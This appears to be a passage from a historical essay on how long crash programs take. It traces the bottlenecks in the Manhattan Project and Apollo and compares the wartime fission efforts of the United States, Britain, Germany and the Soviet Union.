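In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb might need three times as much material as the project had assumed the previous autumn. Groves responded in September by doubling the size of Y-12. More construction could not have prevented this kind of delay, because the required quantity depended on measurements that physicists hadn't finished making.

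When the first racetrack started that autumn, the tanks leaked, the magnets pulled them out of line, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnet coils. Groves shut it down on 15 December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The second racetrack, which started in January 1944, broke down nearly as often. By the end of February it had made about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12 percent, which contained about 24 grams of uranium-235. The first four racetracks did not all run together until April.

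Physicists at Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory helped by working out how to put several beams into one tank, which raised output without new buildings. But the improvements came faster than the factories could use them, and in 1944 Groves left the completed racetracks as they were because there was no time to rebuild them. Y-12 depended much more on operators, who numbered almost 22,000 by the spring of 1945.

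One inexpensive way to ease the shortage came from outside the project. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had been enriching uranium by thermal diffusion, heating one wall of a tall pipe and cooling the other so that the lighter atoms drifted toward the hot side. The uranium committee had dismissed this method in 1940, and Bush and Conant had judged it too slow in 1942. In April 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it to make slightly enriched feed for Y-12. Groves ordered a plant with 2,142 pipes, compared with 100 in Abelson's, and gave the contractor ninety days to get it running. The plant used steam from K-25's power station and cost about one percent of the project's budget. The project could presumably have had the plant a year earlier if Groves had kept up with the Navy's work.

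### Fuel slugs and a reactor that stopped

Hanford's reactors were fueled with many short uranium cylinders, called slugs, each sealed in an aluminum can to keep the cooling water off the metal. A leaking can could damage the reactor. By late 1943 only one company, Alcoa, was still working on the canning process, and many of its cans failed their vacuum tests because of bad welds. In the summer of 1944, with the first reactor almost finished, there still weren't enough good slugs to load it.

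Operators placed the first slugs on 13 September and started the reactor two weeks later. After three hours at record power its output began to fall, and by the next evening the reactor had stopped. It restarted by itself the following morning, then lost power again. The cause was xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and decays within hours. It built up until the reactor stopped, and the reactor restarted once enough of it had decayed.

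DuPont's engineers had given the reactor many more fuel channels than the physicists' design called for, and some scientists had complained that the company was being too cautious. Loading more of the channels gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon. Without the extra channels, the project would have had to rebuild the reactor or start another. The first irradiated slugs came out on Christmas Day. They had to cool for several weeks before chemists could process them, and adding staff could not shorten the wait.

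### Priorities and substitutes

The wartime government rated orders by importance, and suppliers filled those with higher ratings first. In the summer of 1942 the bomb project's rating was too low for it to get scarce materials reliably, partly because the scientists and the Army had no way to settle their disagreements. That June Bush and Conant had warned Roosevelt and his advisers that rapid work on the bomb was bound to interfere with other war programs, and advised starting with the parts that interfered least. Groves secured a better rating within two days of taking command in September.

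A high priority rating didn't help when the country lacked the goods. The magnets at Y-12 needed more copper than was available, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the coils. Electronic tubes, generators and regulators had no such substitute, and shortages of them were the most serious threat to Groves's deadline. Uranium ore, however, was plentiful. The project expected to need 150 tons through the middle of 1944, and 1,200 tons of high-grade ore were already stored on Staten Island.

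### The plutonium crisis of 1944

The simplest way to set off a bomb is to keep the material in two pieces, each below the critical mass, and fire one into the other with a gun. Los Alamos planned to do this with both uranium-235 and plutonium. However, a stray neutron can start the chain reaction while the pieces are still coming together, and the bomb then melts or blows itself apart before much of the material has split.

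Some heavy nuclei split without being hit by anything, a process called spontaneous fission, and release neutrons. Plutonium-239 rarely does this, but if it stays in a reactor and absorbs another neutron, it becomes plutonium-240, which does so often. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this possibility. The tiny samples that physicists had made with cyclotrons contained too little plutonium-240 to show how serious the problem was, because cyclotrons expose uranium to far fewer neutrons than reactors do.

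Reactor-made plutonium reached Los Alamos from X-10 in the spring of 1944, and Emilio Segrè's group found that it emitted so many neutrons that even the fastest practical gun would have been too slow. Removing the plutonium-240 that emitted them would have meant separating two plutonium isotopes that differ by a single unit of mass, a harder version of the problem that already occupied most of Oak Ridge. On 17 July the laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun, which was the only easy way to use the plutonium Hanford was about to produce.

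The alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium go off together and squeeze it until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. This works much faster than a gun, but the squeeze must be almost perfectly even. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing the idea since 1943 with little support. Late that year the mathematician John von Neumann showed that faster, stronger implosions would need less plutonium, whatever its purity. Oppenheimer then brought in the explosives chemist George Kistiakowsky.

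In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised most of the laboratory around implosion. According to the staff lists in the Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*, a few groups inside the ordnance division worked on implosion before the crisis. Afterwards the laboratory had two new divisions, one for the physics of the weapon and one for explosives. Five groups in the physics division were each developing a different way to observe a metal ball as it collapsed, using X-rays, magnetic fields, electrical contacts, a radioactive source or a particle accelerator called a betatron. This repeated the five-method strategy on a smaller scale. Edwin McMillan, who had been running the gun program, took over the magnetic method.

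Conant also sent Los Alamos every scientist that Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare. By 1944 Chicago could spare quite a few, because DuPont had taken over the reactors and the Chicago physicists had become consultants. Los Alamos tested the implosion bomb one day short of a year after it gave up the plutonium gun. Ord doubts that implosion would have been ready in time without von Neumann, Kistiakowsky and Edward Teller, which suggests that the quality of the recruits mattered more than their number. He also raises the possibility that knowing about plutonium-240 earlier would have hurt the project, because its leaders might have given up on plutonium altogether.

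### Why Los Alamos tested only one design

The project dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having exploded one. The designers could check the gun by firing it, and they used measurements on small amounts of uranium-235 to predict how the material would behave once the pieces met. A test would also have used up the only uranium bomb expected for months, since in August 1944 Groves had promised one by 1 August 1945 and only one or two more by the end of that year.

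Only a full explosion could show whether an implosion bomb would work. Kistiakowsky's staff could set off explosives around dummy metal, but no one could be sure that the explosives would squeeze real plutonium evenly enough. A small-scale test was impossible because, as Smyth points out, there is no explosion below the critical mass. The theorists' forecasts of the yield were also unreliable. In the autumn of 1944 they expected the first weapon to equal 1,000 tons of TNT, and by the following April they expected 5,000 tons. The test on 16 July 1945, which Oppenheimer named Trinity, released the equivalent of about 18,600 tons.

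Hanford could replace the plutonium within weeks, so the project could spare enough for a test. Planning began in March, and the date slipped only 12 days, from 4 July to 16 July. The Army had ordered a 200-ton steel container to save the plutonium if the explosion failed, but the planners did not use it in the test.

### Where the money and labor went

Ord puts the cost of the whole program at $1.83 billion up to the end of the war in August 1945. The usual figure of $2.2 billion includes later spending. The dollar amounts below are calculated from his percentages of the $1.83 billion.

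| Item | Share | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge plants and town | 60% | $1,100m |
| Hanford plutonium plant | 20% | $370m |
| Special materials and heavy-water plants | 6% | $110m |
| Los Alamos | 4% | $73m |
| Other research and development | 4% | $73m |
| Bombers and crew training | 4% | $73m |
| Government overhead | 2% | $37m |

About 86 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending went on making fissile material, and 8 percent on science and weapon design. Gaseous diffusion and the electromagnetic plant each cost about a quarter of the total. Uranium-235 cost about three times as much as plutonium and yielded fewer bombs. Two-thirds of all spending was on construction.

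Ord estimates that the project took about 220,000 person-years of labor, again with two-thirds in construction. Nobody counted the scientists at the time, but Ord cites an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate of 6,000 to 10,000. If all of them had worked for the full three years of the main effort, they would have supplied 8 to 14 percent of the labor.

Ord warns against judging a project's difficulty by its budget. He distinguishes "grind", steady progress that money and ordinary labor can buy, from "insight", sudden progress that a few very able people produce. Doubling the money for science would have added only 8 percent to the project's total cost, but there were almost no more scientists of the right kind to hire.

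### The critical path

A project made up of several chains of steps can't finish before the slowest chain, which planners call the critical path. Only shortening a step on that path brings the finishing date forward, because time saved on other steps is spent waiting.

| Step | Uranium bomb | Plutonium bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt approves the plants | Dec 1942 | Dec 1942 |
| Construction starts | Feb 1943 (Y-12) | Aug 1943 (Hanford) |
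| First plant runs | late 1943, with breakdowns | Sept 1944 |
| First production material reaches Los Alamos | early 1944 | Feb 1945 |
| Design fixed | Feb 1945 | Mar 1945 |
| Material arrives in quantity | summer 1945 | from May 1945 |
| Test | none | 16 July 1945 |
| Use | 6 Aug 1945 | 9 Aug 1945 |

Production of uranium-235 at Oak Ridge determined when the uranium bomb would be ready. Los Alamos fixed the design in February 1945 and then waited about five months, mainly for this material. Better theory would have changed the date only if it had shown that less uranium-235 was enough.

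The plutonium bomb depended on two sequences of work that took nearly the same time. Hanford had to build its plant, can the uranium slugs, solve the xenon problem and let the irradiated slugs cool, and it delivered plutonium in quantity from May 1945. Los Alamos settled the implosion design in March but still had to learn to shape plutonium metal, which is very hard to work because its properties change with temperature. If more physicists had perfected implosion sooner, the test might have moved from July to late May or June. It could hardly have happened earlier, because there was not enough plutonium for a test before then.

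They couldn't easily have discovered the plutonium-240 problem sooner either, because the sample had to be made in a reactor. X-10 took nine months to build and started in November 1943. But a larger staff could have worked seriously on implosion during 1943, when it was a side project, and the news from Segrè's group would then have been less of a shock.

The two bombs were ready within days of each other. Ord thinks this probably reflects strict timetables and a willingness to spend whatever was needed to meet them, rather than careful balancing of effort. But Groves did keep moving money and people toward whichever part was furthest behind, which tends to make parallel lines of work finish together. Some coincidence is also likely.

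Extra physicists would have helped most before the plants were designed. The centrifuge is the best example. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work with fairly minor changes based on existing engineering, and it became about fifty times as efficient as the other enrichment methods. Ord blames the wartime failure on engineers who settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. A few more people with time to start again might have made much of Oak Ridge unnecessary, but they would have had to succeed by about the end of 1942 to affect the date of the bomb.

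## Program histories: Apollo and the time taken by testing

Apollo's engineers spent much of their time testing whether the machines worked. They had to fire engines on the ground thousands of times, join parts from different factories, and fly the whole rocket before they could trust it with a crew. NASA could buy the metal, fuel and electronics it needed, whereas the bomb project had been short of fissile material.

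### What existed before Kennedy's speech

The landing came 98 months after Kennedy's speech of 25 May 1961, but some of the work was much older. NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023), the online edition of the agency's history of the Moon rocket, traces the rocket's main engine, the F-1, to an Air Force project of 1955. By 1957 its maker, Rocketdyne, had produced a full-scale thrust chamber, the part in which the fuel burns. NASA inherited the project and in January 1959 gave Rocketdyne a contract for an engine with 1.5 million pounds of thrust, although no existing rocket or mission could use it. On 6 April 1961, seven weeks before the speech, a prototype chamber reached 1.64 million pounds. The landing came about 14 years after the Air Force project began.

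NASA's smaller Saturn I rocket was also well advanced. Rocketdyne adapted the rocket's engine from one already used on missiles, so a prototype was running less than four months after the September 1958 contract. The Saturn I first flew in October 1961.

NASA had also been planning to go to the Moon. George Low, a headquarters official, lobbied colleagues until they chose a landing as the long-range goal of human spaceflight in June 1959 (Logsdon, *Project Apollo*). That December, NASA's long-range plan put a crewed flight to the Moon "beyond 1970" (NASA, 1959). A year later, the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960) was more pessimistic.

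| Forecast | Forecaster | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 1959 | NASA's long-range plan | crewed flight to the Moon after 1970 |
| Dec 1960 | President's science advisers | landing about 1975 |
| Feb 1961 | Low's working group at NASA | landing between 1968 and 1971 |
| Apr 1961 | NASA, assuming an accelerated effort | first attempt in 1967 |
| Apr 1961 | Wernher von Braun, assuming an "all-out crash program" | landing in 1967 or 1968 |

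The landing came in July 1969, later than the hopeful forecasts of April 1961 but within the range that Low's group had given more than three months before Kennedy's speech. The group also believed that a landing required no invention or breakthrough, and it put the cost at $7 billion, little more than a third of what Apollo cost. The group's forecast of the date doesn't show that the landing would have happened without Kennedy, since Eisenhower's last budget contained no money for human spaceflight after Project Mercury.

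The science advisers arrived at 1975 by assuming that NASA would develop a smaller Saturn rocket first, with the Moon rocket seven years behind it. They expected the Moon rocket to have about six F-1 engines, and the Saturn V, whose first stage NASA settled in January 1962, had five. With Kennedy's money, NASA could develop a rocket almost as large as the one they expected while it was still testing the smaller one. This overlap plausibly explains most of the time NASA gained on their forecast, though the advisers had called their projections beyond 1970 "crude estimates."

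### Dividing the work and fitting it together

According to *The Program Management Concept*, a history of how NASA ran Apollo, more than 500 contractors worked on the program. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third, while Rocketdyne supplied the main engines and IBM the instruments. More than 250 subcontractors provided parts for the Saturn rockets. NASA's procurement actions rose from about 44,000 in 1960 to almost 300,000 in 1965. NASA's *Stages to Saturn* puts the number of companies that contributed to the first Saturn V flight at more than 20,000, which presumably includes the suppliers' own suppliers.

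Dividing the work let companies design their parts at the same time, often before NASA knew exactly what it wanted. NASA chose North American to build the Apollo spacecraft in November 1961, but took almost another year to decide how it would reach the Moon. The options included a direct flight on an even larger rocket and assembly in Earth orbit. NASA settled on lunar orbit rendezvous, in which a small lander goes down to the surface while the main ship stays in orbit around the Moon. This plan needed only one Saturn V launch per mission. By the time NASA decided, almost 18 of the 98 months had passed, but work on the engines and spacecraft had continued. Starting early also led to rework. The F-1's designers had to guess what kind of rocket the engine would go into, and had to change some of its connections when NASA decided.

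NASA hired General Electric to help integrate the rocket and spacecraft and to build the equipment for checking them before launch. *Chariots for Apollo*, the agency's history of the spacecraft, quotes a General Electric manager who recalled that the staff in Houston "considered us Headquarters spies." The centers preferred to coordinate through joint panels, and by May 1963 there were so many that headquarters created a board to keep track of them. The centers still missed chances to help each other. The Marshall center in Alabama, where von Braun's team developed the Saturn rockets, was struggling with the F-1 engine but ignored an offer of help from the Lewis center, NASA's leading propulsion laboratory.

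NASA also had to decide how far to check its contractors' work. Von Braun's engineers were so worried about the Saturn V's second stage that they took apart every one North American delivered and examined every part, which almost stopped production. James Webb, NASA's administrator, told them to trust American industry. One of the engineers then showed him a rag and said this was the kind of thing they found inside. They compromised by setting aside 10 percent of NASA's funding for in-house expertise, including checks on contractors.

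Even good parts could fail to work together, and engineers often found this out only after assembling the rocket. In March 1967 the first Saturn V had 1,200 open problems, and teams at the launch site planned to clear 80 a day. In June, after workers had stacked the stages, North American found some 80 weld flaws in another copy of the second stage. The one in the stack had similar flaws, so workers had to unstack the rocket. The practice countdown took three weeks instead of about one. The rocket flew on 9 November 1967, ten months after the date NASA had set in 1963.

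NASA saved some time by practising on substitutes for the flight hardware. In May 1966, for example, it rolled out a Saturn V built only for testing the launch site, so crews could work on the site's problems while the real stages were still in the factories.

### The F-1 and its three thousand test firings

The F-1 burned three tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen every second. These entered the chamber through the injector, a metal plate about a metre across with 3,700 holes for fuel and 2,600 for oxygen. If the fuel burns slightly unevenly, a pressure wave runs across the chamber. The wave can disturb the burning in a way that strengthens the next wave. This process, called combustion instability, can destroy an engine.

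*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reports that combustion became unstable without any outside disturbance in 20 of the first 44 full-scale injector tests, between January 1959 and May 1960, with pressure swings larger than the average chamber pressure. Rocketdyne tried enlarging the injector from the smaller Saturn I engine, but that failed too. On 28 June 1962 instability destroyed an F-1 on the test stand, and two more engines were lost by the end of January 1963.

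In October 1962 NASA and Rocketdyne began an all-out effort called Project First. There was no adequate theory of instability, and von Braun complained that the industry had been forced into "almost a completely empirical approach" that was slow and expensive. Engineers ran about 3,200 full-scale tests on the F-1. About 2,000 of these took place during the four years of Project First, roughly ten a week. They tried 14 patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, the copper ridges that divide the injector's face into compartments and interrupt the waves. About two-thirds of the Project First tests used a single combination of holes and baffles, which developed into the flight version.

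An engine that becomes unstable only now and then is hard to test. The number of successive good firings needed to be 95 percent sure that the failure rate is below p is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Testing for a failure rate of 1 percent would take about 300 firings, and engineers would have to start again after every design change. Instead, they set off an explosive charge weighing less than a gram inside the running engine and timed how long combustion took to settle. Instability lasted more than 1.6 seconds in early tests, but the final design recovered in less than a tenth of a second. Every firing now gave useful information about stability, which probably saved more time than extra test stands would have.

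Engineers fixed the problem with small changes, enlarging the fuel holes, adjusting the angles at which the jets met and rearranging the baffles. NASA approved the flight version of the injector in January 1965, 31 months after the engine was lost in June 1962. Even in 1967 William Brennan, a Rocketdyne executive, said that the causes were "still not completely understood." Low's group had been right that a landing needed no breakthrough in theory, but fixing the engine by trial and error still took years.

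Brainerd Holmes, then head of human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, had asked in January 1963 whether to start work on a backup. The engineers persuaded him that it would take effort away from fixing the F-1. The Manhattan Project had instead pursued several ways of making bomb material. The cases differ because Rocketdyne could try many injectors in the same basic engine, while the bomb's planners had to build a different plant for each method.

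Leonard Bostwick, an engine manager at Marshall, thought any liquid-fuel rocket engine needed five to seven years to develop. He could predict the kinds of problem and roughly when they would occur, but not the specific faults. New faults appeared when engineers pushed a design beyond earlier experience, when they fitted the engine to its rocket, when full production began and when the engine flew. The F-1 took six years from its NASA contract to the approved injector, and more than seven and a half to full qualification for crewed flight in September 1966. The Saturn I's engine flew after only three years, but it was a modified version of an older one.

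Money helped with the F-1 by paying for test stands and many experimental injectors. It also paid for separate teams to work on the pumps, which failed 11 times during development, and on a special furnace for joining the chamber's cooling tubes. But the results of one round of firings determined what to try next, so doubling the number of stands would not have halved the time. The F-1 probably didn't determine the date of the landing. Marshall first fired all five engines of a first stage together in April 1965, two and a half years before the rocket flew. According to *Building Saturn*, a short account of the rocket's development, the second stage was always behind schedule and nearly caused NASA to miss its deadline.

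### Flying everything at once

Every Saturn V test flight used up a rocket, and most of it could not be recovered for inspection. Engineers could not fly it for hundreds of hours before it carried people, as an aircraft maker can with a new model. Von Braun's team was used to building up gradually. It planned to launch the first Saturn V with only the first stage working and the second rocket with two working stages, then fly all three stages, and finally add the spacecraft.

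George Mueller, who had worked on Air Force missiles, succeeded Holmes in September 1963 and asked two of his staff for the odds of landing on the Moon by 1970. They estimated one in ten, according to *Chariots for Apollo*. In a memo of 31 October, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) told the centers to fly "all-up" as early as possible, meaning that the first Saturn V would have three working stages and a complete spacecraft.

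Von Braun's senior staff reacted with "shock and incredulity," as one of them recalled. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V, showed visitors from headquarters models of the Saturn V and the Minuteman, an Air Force missile that had used all-up testing, to point out how much simpler the missile was. Mueller had good answers, some of which von Braun recounts in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, although he misdates the argument to 1964. A rocket with water ballast in place of its upper stages would be much shorter, so it would not fly like the real one. Filling full-size upper stages with liquid hydrogen would solve that, but then NASA might as well burn it. Von Braun's deputy, Eberhard Rees, later added that NASA would have had to rebuild the launch site for every new configuration.

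Mueller's plan, all-up testing, can also require fewer flights. If nothing goes wrong, it takes one flight and step-by-step testing takes four. If the first stage fails, NASA has to repeat the test under either plan. But with all-up testing, a first-stage failure also destroys everything above it. The first Saturn V cost $135 million and its spacecraft another $45 million. Several new parts may also fail together, which makes the causes harder to separate.

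NASA's *Stages to Saturn* attributes the decision partly to pressure on President Johnson to hold NASA's budget below $5 billion. But Mueller sent his memo three weeks before Johnson took office, so this pressure can only have helped keep the policy in place. The memo does mention recent budget reviews, and Congress was already cutting NASA's request that year.

The first Saturn V flight, Apollo 4, went almost perfectly. NASA scheduled 4,098 measurements during the flight, according to *Apollo 4*, an account of the mission. Von Braun admitted to Rudolph afterwards that he had never thought a flawless three-stage flight was possible on the first try.

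The second flight, Apollo 6, on 4 April 1968, went much worse. The whole rocket shook lengthwise, two of the second stage's five engines shut down, and the third stage's engine wouldn't restart in orbit. One of the two second-stage engines was working properly but received a shutdown signal meant for its neighbour. The other two engine failures came from a fuel line with flexible, accordion-like sections. On the ground, the very cold hydrogen in the line turned the surrounding air to liquid, which damped the vibration. In the vacuum of space there was no air to do this. When Rocketdyne tested eight such lines in a vacuum chamber, all of them broke within 100 seconds. Engineers demonstrated repairs for the shaking and the fuel lines in August, about four months after the flight.

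The time saved by all-up testing depends on what NASA would otherwise have done. *Stages to Saturn* estimates that the step-by-step plan would have needed four flights in place of one, with 12 extra months for preparation. Von Braun had expected at least ten uncrewed flights and a landing on about the seventeenth Saturn V, but the landing came on the sixth. The last launches before the landing were about ten weeks apart, and at that pace eleven more flights would have taken roughly 25 months. A 12-month delay would have moved the landing to mid-1970 and a 25-month delay would have moved it to mid-1971, so NASA would have missed Kennedy's deadline either way.

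The 12-month estimate is the better measure of the time saved by all-up testing alone. Much of the larger saving came from later decisions to put a crew on the rocket after fewer test flights. Mueller's official schedule of 1963 had six uncrewed Saturn V flights before the first crewed one, although he told planners that two successful ones might be enough. NASA flew only two, and the second was hardly a success. The third Saturn V flight, Apollo 8, carried three astronauts around the Moon in December 1968.

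Apollo 8 also shows how NASA could save time by changing the order of the work. Its crew was supposed to test the lunar module, the lander, in Earth orbit, but by August 1968 the lander was running so late that the flight would have slipped into 1969. Low proposed going to the Moon without the lander and testing it on the next flight, so that its delay no longer held up tests of the main spacecraft.

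### The Apollo 1 fire

NASA had scheduled the first crewed Apollo flight, an Earth-orbit test on the smaller Saturn IB, for 21 February 1967. On 27 January, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee died when a flash fire broke out in their spacecraft during a checkout on the launch pad.

NASA already knew of the danger. In August 1962 it had directed North American to fill the cabin with pure oxygen, in which materials burn far more readily than in air. The system specifications of 1963 required designers to minimize the fire hazard throughout the spacecraft. After the accident, engineers replaced many of the materials with less flammable ones, changed the cabin atmosphere for tests and launch preparations, and fitted a one-piece hatch that opened quickly. These changes show that the earlier design fell far short of the 1963 requirement, but they don't establish which step, if any,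 was rushed. However, NASA was preparing to put a crew on the spacecraft's third flight, under a schedule designed to reach crewed flights after as few tests as possible. It had time for the redesign only once the fire had halted crewed flights.

The first crewed flight, Apollo 7, took off on 11 October 1968, almost 20 months late. The landing probably slipped by much less, because other parts of the program were late too. The first Saturn V would have missed its January 1967 date even without the fire. The rocket for the first lunar module test stood at its launch pad from April 1967 to January 1968, partly because the module arrived late and its engines leaked. The first crewed Saturn V flight came eight months after the official date in Mueller's 1963 schedule, so the fire alone delayed that part of the program by roughly eight months at most. In November 1967 NASA planned to land in late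 1969 after many earlier flights, some of which it later dropped.

### Four years after the spending peak

NASA's budget peaked in 1965, about halfway between Kennedy's speech and the landing, whereas the Manhattan Project's monthly spending peaked only 11 months before the first test. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts the cost of NASA's new facilities at more than $2.2 billion over the decade, 90 percent of it before 1966. The remaining time before the landing went mostly to testing, assembly and repair.

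| Period | Months | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| First firing of a complete first stage (Apr 1965) to first Saturn V flight (Nov 1967) | 31 | Ground tests, assembly, repairs to the first rocket, work on the spacecraft after the fire |
| First Saturn V flight to Apollo 8 (Dec 1968) | 13 | Second uncrewed flight, repairs to the engines, first crewed flight of the redesigned spacecraft |
| Apollo 8 to the landing (July 1969) | 7 | Test of the lander in Earth orbit, rehearsal in lunar orbit, landing |

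Three-fifths of these 51 months had passed before a Saturn V left the ground.

Money sped up work that different groups could do at the same time. NASA could build factories, test stands and the launch site at once, and pay separate companies to develop each stage, the engines and the spacecraft. In its 1959 plan, NASA expected extra funding to help mainly by making essential engineering developments more certain to finish on time. Too little money early on could also cause delays. Holmes told Congress in March 1963 that NASA's refusal to ask for additional funds had already delayed Apollo and the two-person Gemini program by four or five months. He was then fighting Webb for a larger share of the budget, so he had reason to exaggerate.

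Extra money did much less to speed up work that depended on earlier results. Engineers couldn't fix the flaw in the fuel lines until the lines had broken in flight, and they couldn't fit the stages together until the slowest contractor had delivered. The President's Science Advisory Committee had predicted in 1960 that extra flight tests would lengthen the program without raising annual spending much, because NASA would have to run them one after another. NASA could have bought more rockets, but it would still have had to study each flight before risking a crew on the next. It saved time on this work mainly by flying fewer tests, which meant accepting more risk. The final vacuum and firing tests of Apollo 8's repairs ended on 18 December 1968, three days before its crew took off.

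## Comparisons between countries: how much time the crash effort saved

Program histories can show which steps took longest, but not when the result would have come without a crash program. One way to estimate that is to compare countries that pursued the same goal with less effort or a later start. Apollo offers no such comparison, because no other country has landed people on the Moon. But the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all worked on fission during the Second World War, which Ord calls "something of a natural experiment."

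Comparing the countries is a poor experiment in some ways, because there are only five cases and they influenced one another. British calculations helped persuade the Americans, Soviet spies copied from both, and fear of a German bomb drove the Allied effort. A rich, safe country would probably have built a bomb sooner than a poor, invaded one even if both had tried equally hard, so the gaps between their dates exaggerate the effect of effort alone. The comparison is better at showing which advantages were not enough, since something else must have held back a country that had the right idea early and still had no bomb years later.

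| Country | Official work began | Scale | Main shortages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Oct 1939, all-out from Dec 1941 | $1.83 billion by Aug 1945 | Fissile material | Test in July 1945 |
| Britain | Spring 1940 | About £500,000 in 1943 | Steel, skilled workers | Joined the American project, own test in 1952 |
| Germany | 1939 | About 10 million marks | Uranium, heavy water, cyclotrons | No self-sustaining chain reaction |
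| Soviet Union | 1939 or 1940, all-out from Aug 1945 | About 20 scientists in 1943, later some 600,000 people in all | Uranium, heavy industry | Test in Aug 1949 |
| Japan | 1941 | About 100 researchers | Uranium | No bomb |

### Britain: the right idea and too little industry

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a memorandum arguing that a bomb needed only about a kilogram of nearly pure uranium-235, where earlier estimates had run to tons. The government formed the MAUD Committee to check the idea, and in July 1941 the committee reported that ten kilograms would be enough. The committee thought a bomb could be ready in about two years, according to Atomic Archive's *Turning the Corner*. Prime Minister Winston Churchill approved a program that summer. *Crucial? Helpful? Practically Nil?* (Lee 2022) describes him as the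 first national leader to do so.

The committee had the physics roughly right but badly underestimated the industrial work. It priced a plant that could make ten uranium bombs a year at $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much, according to Ord. A year after the report, Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled men to build even a pilot separation plant, Andrew Brown writes in a chapter on British-American nuclear cooperation. Fakley's *The British Mission* puts Britain's spending on the work in 1943 at about half a million pounds, or $2 million. The US Army spent $345 million on the Manhattan Project that year. British officials considered an independent program, concluded that it couldn't affect the war in Europe, and sent their scientists to America instead.

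After the war an American law cut off Britain's access to American work on the bomb. In January 1947 the British government formally decided to build its own, and it tested one in October 1952, 69 months later. The Americans had needed 43 months from their decision to make an all-out effort. Britain took longer even though several of its scientists had led groups at Los Alamos and so began with knowledge that nobody had in 1941. This was partly because each of them had seen only some of the project, and Britain still had to learn to produce fissile material. But the British program was also much smaller and lacked the urgency of wartime.

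### Germany: a program that never started

German officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939, months before Roosevelt appointed his committee. Germany then roughly kept pace with the United States in reactor physics for three years. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, note that around May 1942 Werner Heisenberg and a colleague in Leipzig built an experimental pile that gave out more neutrons than its source put in. Fermi's group reached the same point a month or two later. By the end of 1944 the United States was operating two large plutonium reactors, while Germany still had no reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

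The two countries were less equal in 1942 than the experiments suggest, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that scale made the difference. Fermi's pile contained 32 tons of graphite, and the Leipzig pile held 140 kilograms of heavy water. The Americans had also made small samples of plutonium in a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles to bombard a target. Germany had no large working cyclotron until shortly before the end of the war. Its scientists knew in principle that a reactor would produce a new explosive element, but they couldn't make enough of it to study.

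Popp and colleagues estimate that the German work cost about 10 million marks. They calculate that 2 billion marks would have been about as heavy a burden on the German economy as $2 billion was on the American one, so Germany spent about one two-hundredth as much relative to the size of its economy. Germany produced 13.7 tons of uranium metal during the war, less than a seventh of what was needed to fill X-10, the small reactor at Oak Ridge. Heavy water was just as scarce. Heisenberg's last pile, in the spring of 1945, had 1.4 tons. The Americans used 6.3 tons in an experimental reactor that ran at 300 kilowatts, and at that power a reactor would need more than 70 years to make the plutonium for one bomb.

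Ord attributes Germany's dependence on heavy water to a faulty measurement that ruled out graphite. Popp and colleagues cite newer research showing that the measurement was correct for German graphite, which was less pure than American graphite. In either case, Germany could get heavy water only in small amounts, mainly from one plant in occupied Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

Historians disagree about whether the Germans tried to build a bomb at all. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, holds that the state never made the necessary industrial effort but that the scientists did what they could with the resources they had. In his account, a new weapon had little priority while Germany seemed to be winning, and when the war turned in early 1942 the Army wanted projects with quick results. Popp and colleagues agree that the state didn't try but deny that the scientists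 did what they could. They argue that a bomb program "was never started", because nobody in Germany wrote anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and so officials had no basis for a decision. They also point to some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays that German journals published during the war, which suggests that the physicists had time for other things. A few writers claim instead that the Germans did work on a bomb. An article in Physics World describes a combined fission and fusion device that German scientists supposedly designed late in the war, which Popp and colleagues dismiss as physically impossible.

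The dispute does not matter much for measuring the effect of a crash program, because both sides agree that Germany never expanded the work. The German case shows how far a technically advanced country got in six years without a crash program, and is not an example of one that failed.

### The Soviet Union: four years, with help

Soviet physics was strong before the war. The Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in April 1940, and according to a RAND study reported by Time, Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any country's. In 1943, after Germany had invaded, the Soviet project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

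The Soviet Union also had excellent spies. In September 1941 Moscow received a summary of the MAUD report at about the time American scientists saw it. In March 1943 spies reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb. Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, because they had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, the material that slows the neutrons. Once they knew that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, they quickly worked out that it was better to space lumps of uranium through the moderator.

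The Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising the historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb, reports that Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when the Americans were about to test. Stalin authorised a crash program immediately after Hiroshima, and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, could have anything he asked for, according to a review of the same book in The New York Review of Books. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

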